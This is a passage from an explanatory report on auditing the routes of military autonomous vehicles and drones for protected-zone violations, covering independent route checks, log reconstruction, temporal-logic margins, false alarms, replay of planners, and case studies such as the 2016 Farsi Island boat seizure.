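| Software fault in the planner | May release an unlawful route | Check refuses the route | Check refuses the route |
| Vehicle drifts off its route | No protection | Geofence or shield can act | Geofence or shield can act |
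| Zone missing from the map | Fails | Fails | Fails if both use the same map |

How much protection a separate check adds depends on how independent it is of the planner. Suppose software faults make the planner's constraint fail on 1 mission in 100 and the check fail on 1 in 100. If the faults are unrelated, both fail together on 1 mission in 10,000. Now suppose the planner and the check read the same map, and the relevant zone is missing from it on 1 mission in 200. The combined failure rate is then about 1 in 200, and further work on the software will hardly reduce it. A second source of map data, such as a list of zones that the legal adviser keeps, would help more.

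The two components also need compatible margins. If the planner keeps 60 metres from a zone and the check requires 80, the planner's best route may pass at 65 metres and the check will refuse it every time. Setting the planner's margin slightly larger than the check's prevents this. Refusals should then be rare, and each one is a reason to look for a fault, such as an outdated map in one component.

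## How are violations found in mission records?

A mission record is the stored set of plans, positions, map versions, commands and decisions from one mission. Auditors look for violations by comparing the record with the rules that applied. If they take those rules from the planner's files, they will miss the violation when a convoy drives through a hospital zone that those files omit. The planner's time and risk figures won't raise suspicion either, because leaving out a rule never makes the best route's overall score worse.

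Auditors need a list of rules from outside the planning software, such as one the legal adviser keeps. Liu, Hojjati and colleagues built this separation into *AliDrone* (2018), a system for civilian drones. The auditor keeps a register of no-fly zones, gives each operator the zones near a planned flight, and afterwards checks the drone's recorded positions against the register.

The list must also be the one in force on the day of the mission. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks radio calls and aircraft movements against international procedures. It was tried on the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191, whose crew had permission to use one runway at Lexington, Kentucky, but took off from a shorter one. The monitor flagged the take-off clearance for not naming a runway, but the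 rule requiring this was not in force in 2006. An auditor who tested last year's missions against today's closed zones would make similar false findings.

For each mission, auditors need the zones legally in force to find violations, and the zones in the planner's database to explain them. For example, a convoy breaks the agreement if it crosses a hospital zone after the zone takes effect but before staff enter it in the database, even though its route complies with all the maps it has.

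### From logs to a track

The auditor starts by aligning the clocks, because the vehicle, the control station and headquarters may each timestamp events by its own clock. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) deals with clocks that agree only within a known bound, so that each event could have happened at any time in a window around its timestamp. Suppose the parties reserve a road for aid trucks from 08:00, and a supply robot leaves it at 07:59:50 by its own clock. If that clock may be off by up to 30 seconds, the robot left between 07:59:20 and 08:00:20, and the auditor can't tell whether it was late.

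Next, the auditor rebuilds the track. Pixhawk, a common autopilot board for drones, stores sensor readings, vehicle status and control inputs on a memory card. *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (2023) uses such a card to reconstruct a surveillance drone's flight of 2 minutes 26 seconds, up to the drone's capture near the tenth waypoint. The control station may hold a second set of positions. *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (2021), a paper on drone forensics, calls choosing between contradictory sources a big challenge. An auditor can postpone that choice by keeping both tracks and testing each for violations.

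The auditor then lays the track over the protected areas in force at each moment, tests every rule, and reviews each apparent violation by hand. If the rules are written in temporal logic, software can test them automatically.

*Data Comets* (2020) reports from interviews that people who read drone logs professionally usually start with an overview of the flight, look for anything that went wrong, locate when and where it happened, and then search for the cause. This order suits crashes and failed commands. But a convoy that drives smoothly through a hospital zone leaves no fault in its log, so the auditor has to check every mission against the map.

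### Between two position fixes

An auditor who checks only a robot's recorded positions can miss its crossing of a hospital zone. If the robot travels at 10 metres per second and records its position every 10 seconds, the recorded positions are 100 metres apart. If it crosses 80 metres of the zone, there is a one-in-five chance that none of them falls inside.

Joining consecutive fixes with straight lines can reveal violations between them. *PLA for Drone RID Frames via Motion Estimation and Consistency Verification* (2026), which proposes a way to authenticate the positions that drones broadcast, tests the whole of each line against no-fly zones. This catches the 80-metre crossing if the robot drove straight, but the robot may have left that line and returned to it between fixes.

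Liu and colleagues instead calculate everywhere the vehicle could have been. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances from some point to the two fixes. The vehicle can have visited that point only if

d₁ + d₂ ≤ v × t,

where v is its top speed and t is the time between the fixes. The points that satisfy this form an ellipse. If the robot's top speed is 15 metres per second, it could have covered 150 metres in those 10 seconds, enough to go 56 metres to one side and return. If the ellipse doesn't touch the zone, the robot cannot have entered. If it does, the log leaves the question open. With a fix every second, the possible detour shrinks to 5.6 metres.

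To test the method, the researchers drove a car for about a mile past 94 houses and treated each house as a small no-fly zone. Thirty-nine pairs of consecutive fixes were inconclusive at two fixes per second, and nine were inconclusive at three per second. Even at up to five per second, a pair was inconclusive where the receiver had missed an update. These counts are probably higher than necessary, because the method uses the US speed limit for drones, 100 miles per hour, and a car on a residential street is much slower.

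To save effort, AliDrone records more often near a zone and less often elsewhere. On a drive away from an airport, it needed only 14 fixes, while recording once a second took 649. This method works only for zones on the vehicle's map. Near an omitted zone, the recorder would take few fixes where the auditor needs many. A military recorder should therefore use a constant rate, which needs little storage. At five fixes per second and 32 bytes per fix, a three-hour mission takes about 1.7 megabytes.

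### Margins, position error and false alarms

The margins that signal temporal logic calculates also measure how badly a vehicle broke a rule. Suppose a commander orders robots to stay at least 50 metres from a hospital, and one robot's log gives these distances:

| Recorded distance | Minus the required 50 m |
|---|---|
| 140 m | 90 m |
| 60 m | 10 m |
| 25 m | −25 m |
| 90 m | 40 m |

The order applies at every moment, so the margin for the mission is the lowest value, −25 metres. In the usual definition, which *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) restates, a positive margin means the vehicle followed the rule, a negative margin means it broke the rule, and zero is inconclusive. The size of the margin measures by how much the vehicle followed or broke the rule.

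A single margin for the whole mission can hide later violations. If an hour later the robot passes another hospital at a distance of 40 metres, the mission's margin is still −25. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes this problem in live monitoring and calls it "violation masking". An audit should list each violation separately, with its start, end and lowest margin.

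Position error turns the margin into a range. *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2021) computes a worst-case and a best-case margin when positions are known only within limits. If each distance in the table may be wrong by 10 metres, the margin lies between −35 and −15, so the robot broke the order even in the best case. If the error may be 30 metres, the range is −55 to +5, and we can't tell from the log whether the robot broke the order. *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* gives an accuracy of 1.5 metres for standard GPS, which would be enough here, but a robot that has driven for an hour under jamming may be much further off.

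Position error also produces false alarms. Suppose a robot drives along a road 10 metres outside a zone, and its position error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 metres. Each fix then has a 2.3 per cent chance of appearing inside the zone. Over 100 independent fixes, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 90 per cent. In practice, errors persist from one fix to the next, so false alarms are fewer, but each tends to last for several fixes and so looks more like a real crossing.

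The auditor can ignore fixes less than 15 metres inside the boundary, which removes nearly all of these alarms but also misses shallow crossings. For an absolute ban, it is better to keep the sensitive test and have people review the hits. If one mission in 1,000 enters a zone, and the test flags that mission and 2 per cent of the lawful ones, staff review about 21 tracks per 1,000 missions to find one real violation.

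Even with accurate position data, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a vehicle broke a rule. The ban on transit through a hospital zone, for example, depends on the vehicle's load, which the log may not record. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) shows how an added assumption can help determine whether a rule was broken when the rule depends on an unobserved event. If depot papers list shells at departure, and the auditor assumes that robots unload only at stops, then a robot that reached the zone without stopping was carrying shells. If the observations contradict the assumption, the method returns a separate verdict, and the auditor must revise the assumption.

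Missing authorisations raise a similar problem. Luvini and colleagues point out that an authorisation may be absent from a mission record because nobody gave it or because somebody gave it before the recording began. For example, an officer at division level might have lifted the protection of a cultural centre the previous evening, so an auditor has to look beyond the record of one mission.

### How accurate is automated checking?

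There appear to be no published figures for automated audits of military routes. The air-traffic monitor is the nearest comparison, because it also merges several timed sources and tests them against written rules. It transcribes radio calls, uses a language model to turn them into events such as "instruction to descend", and adds the positions that aircraft broadcast. It then checks this combined record against rules written as temporal-logic formulas, such as a requirement that a pilot repeat an instruction within 30 seconds.

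For a test on real traffic, the researchers annotated three busy hours at an airport near Pittsburgh without seeing the monitor's output. They found 12 violations, mostly involving instructions that pilots should have repeated. The monitor had a recall of 0.92, which is the share of real violations that it found, and a precision of 0.79, the share of its alarms that were correct. These figures correspond to 11 violations found, one missed and three false alarms. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

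F1 = 2 × 0.79 × 0.92 / (0.79 + 0.92) = 0.85.

With only 12 violations, one more miss would have lowered recall to 0.83, so the score is a rough estimate.

Most of the difficulty lay in extracting the events. The monitor's logic gave the right verdict in all 1,495 artificial situations built from real events. On the real traffic, replacing the language model that interpreted the radio calls lowered F1 from 0.85 to as little as 0.36, with the same formulas. A route audit mostly avoids this step because positions are already numbers, but it would need the step wherever permissions and route changes exist only as voice messages.

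The Comair crash also shows the effect of a coarse track. The aircraft crossed the line before the wrong runway at 06:05:24, but the reconstruction did not confirm that it was on the runway until 06:06:00. The monitor flagged the take-off 19 seconds before impact.

Drone logs provide a second comparison. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, used a language model to read logs from simulated flights of two open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot. They tested it on 50 logs, half of which contained a fault:

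| Method | Faults found (of 25) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, told which fault to look for | 19 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Language model, not told | 18 | 11 | 0.67 |
| Older detector that uses only motion data | 4 | 15 | 0.18 |

Without a description of the fault, the model found almost as many faults but raised nearly four times as many false alarms. The motion detector did badly because many of these faults leave speed and acceleration looking normal, as a trip through a hospital zone would. Both results favour giving the auditor explicit rules instead of searching logs for anything unusual.

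The faulty logs in the test are not a fair sample of drone faults, because they came from problems that the same system had already detected and people had confirmed. Human review was also still necessary, since two experts in the main study rejected 40 of the 147 problems the system reported.

### Finding the cause

Once the auditor has confirmed that a vehicle entered a protected zone, the rest of the record can show why:

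| Cause | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|
| Omission | The zone was in force, but no map or rule file available to the planner contained it |
| Outdated map | A newer map with the zone existed, but the planner used an older one |
| Outweighed penalty | The chosen route's cost includes a penalty for the zone, and every lawful route cost more |
| Human override | Somebody replaced a lawful route, unlocked the zone or dismissed a warning |
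| Departure from the planned route | The planned route avoids the zone, but the recorded track enters it |

A vehicle with an up-to-date map can still violate a no-fly zone if its route was checked against an older map. Liang and colleagues found that PX4 does not reliably recheck a loaded mission when an operator adds a no-fly zone. To identify this cause, the auditor has to compare the time of the last route check with the time the map changed.

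The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, involved targeting rather than route planning, but its investigation shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. Early accounts of outdated intelligence, such as a March 2026 Reuters report in The Korea Herald, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, point to an outdated map. In July, SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relayed a CNN report that the targeting systems had flagged some records as outdated and that senior commanders had approved some strikes anyway. If that is correct, people overrode a warning. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report. A log of each approval and the warnings each officer saw could help settle the question.

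Zee News also reports that reviewers re-examined the building in later years, but nobody updated the main database. A recent review date is therefore weak evidence that an entry is correct, and the record should also include the reviewer's findings.

### Replay

Replay tests whether a suspected cause was enough to change the route. The auditor first reruns the planner with the original software, settings, map and threats, and checks that it returns the original route. If the routes differ, the record is incomplete. The auditor then changes one input and runs the planner again.

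In the convoy example, the original run returns route A, which passes through the hospital zone, at a cost of 50. With the zone added as a hard constraint, the planner returns route B at a cost of 75, so leaving the zone out changed the route. If adding the zone does not change the planned route, the plan was already lawful, and the auditor should look for an override or a departure from the route.

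A replay can also show that a penalty was too small. With a penalty of 30 and the new threats, route A totals 80 and route B totals 105. Raising the penalty to 60 increases A's total to 110, and the planner switches to B.

The replay must use only the information available at the time. If intelligence staff discovered an ambush site on route B the next morning, adding it to the replay would make route A look better than it did during planning. The auditor has to repeat the test from each point where the software replanned during the mission.

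Learned policies and language-model agents are harder to replay. A policy such as the simulated reconnaissance drone's has no input for a new zone, so the auditor cannot add one, but the missing input is evidence that the zone was omitted. A language model may respond differently on each run. If an agent called an explicit optimiser, the auditor can replay the optimiser alone with the inputs the agent gave it, then check the agent's messages to see whether it had read about the zone and failed to pass it on.

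To make all this possible, a force needs to store:

- the planner's software version, settings, cost weights and random seed;
- the start, destination, load on each leg and threat map;
- every map and rule file that the planner, the separate check and the vehicle used, with the time each arrived;
- the chosen route and several rejected ones, with each cost split into its parts;
- the name of whoever approved or changed the route, and the warnings on their screen;
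- the vehicle's positions at a constant rate, with their source, estimated error and clock offset;
- every refusal, warning and unlocked zone.

Auditors can use rejected routes to find an omission before it causes a violation. Suppose slow traffic near the hospital happens to keep the convoy on route B. An auditor who sees only B has nothing to report, but one who also has route A in the log can see on the map that it crosses the zone without a penalty, and have the zone added before the traffic clears. A planner compares too many partial routes to store them all, but a few distinct alternatives would be enough for this check.

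### What armed forces have published

No armed force appears to have published an audit of a route that an autonomous planner chose. The closest public case involves crewed boats in peacetime. On 12 January 2016, two US Navy riverine boats left Kuwait for Bahrain, 259 nautical miles away, and Iranian forces seized them near Farsi Island in the Persian Gulf. Iran released the boats and their ten sailors the next morning. The Navy published its investigation that June (U.S. Navy, *Navy Releases Results of Riverine Command Boat, Farsi Island Investigation*, 2016).

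The planned route was lawful. It ran down the middle of the Gulf and avoided all territorial waters except those of Kuwait and Bahrain, according to a Fifth Fleet timeline quoted by USNI News (2016). But the boats left four hours late, and the lead boat immediately changed course, without notice or permission, to reach a refuelling ship before sunset, Stars and Stripes reported from the investigation. The new course took them through Saudi and Iranian waters, according to PBS. The command centre that should have been tracking the boats missed the change, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The island appeared on the boats' displays as a small purple dot, according to Press Herald.

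This violation is listed in the table of causes as a departure from the planned route. An auditor who checked only the plan would have passed the mission. The crew changed the route to save time, and a planner without data on territorial waters might have made the same change.

People must review each hit, because an overlay of track and map can establish where a vehicle was but not whether it was allowed to be there. The boats in this case did enter Iranian waters, but the Navy concluded that Iran had broken international law by impeding their innocent passage, the right of ships to cross another state's territorial waters peacefully.

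### Secret, lost and altered records

Mission records reveal depots, supply roads and what a force knows about its enemy, so militaries seldom show them to outsiders. The Navy withheld names and classified information from the Farsi Island report. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that US lawmakers were still demanding the Pentagon's findings more than four months after the Minab strike. Inspectors with security clearance can audit a full record internally, but the other party to a hospital agreement has little reason to trust their findings.

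Cryptography could let an outsider check part of a record. Liu and colleagues suggest encrypting every position with its own key. If somebody reports a violation at 11:00, the operator hands over the keys for the positions just before and after that time and keeps the rest secret. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) applies garbled circuits to rules in temporal logic. Garbled circuits let two parties compute a result without showing each other their data, so an outsider could learn whether a convoy had kept its distance without learning which road it took. Even that answer might confirm that there was a convoy, so a force may agree to such checks only after a delay.

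When a vehicle is lost, its log is usually lost too. After a crash, the operator may have only the last position the control station received. Regularly transmitting a compact log would preserve more, but radio signals can reveal the vehicle's location, and jamming can block them.

The other side may also obtain the log. DefenceTalk reported that Iran cited GPS coordinates from the seized boats as proof that they had been two kilometres inside its waters. When Iran shot down a US drone in 2019, it said the drone had been in Iranian airspace, while the United States said it had been in international airspace. ProPublica reported that an unnamed US official later said there was emerging evidence that the drone or a second, crewed aircraft might have entered Iranian airspace. Each side in such a dispute can publish a track that the other cannot check.

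Someone with access to a vehicle could also edit its log to hide a crossing. AliDrone guards against this by signing each position inside a protected part of the processor, with a key that the operator cannot read. Any later change to the position invalidates the signature. *Privadome* (2022), a system for checking that delivery drones follow privacy rules, also relies on trusted hardware to prove compliance.

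A signature proves that nobody changed the position after the hardware signed it, but the position may still have been wrong when it was signed. AliDrone does not protect against spoofing, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could connect a fake GPS receiver. *Is Alice Really in Wonderland?* (2024) describes a similar weakness in the systems that identify civilian drones by radio, which verify a drone's identity but not the position it reports. Auditors can look for false positions by comparing the log with independent evidence, such as radar tracks, camera images or distance measured from wheel rotation.

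Signed entries can still go missing. Numbering them makes a deletion visible, but the auditor must then decide what a gap means. AliDrone puts the burden of proof on the operator, so if the recorded positions cannot rule out entry into a zone, the auditor concludes that a violation occurred. An armed force could apply a milder rule and open an inquiry whenever a record has a gap near a protected place. It should not treat the gap as proof of a violation, because jamming, battle damage and receiver faults also interrupt logs.
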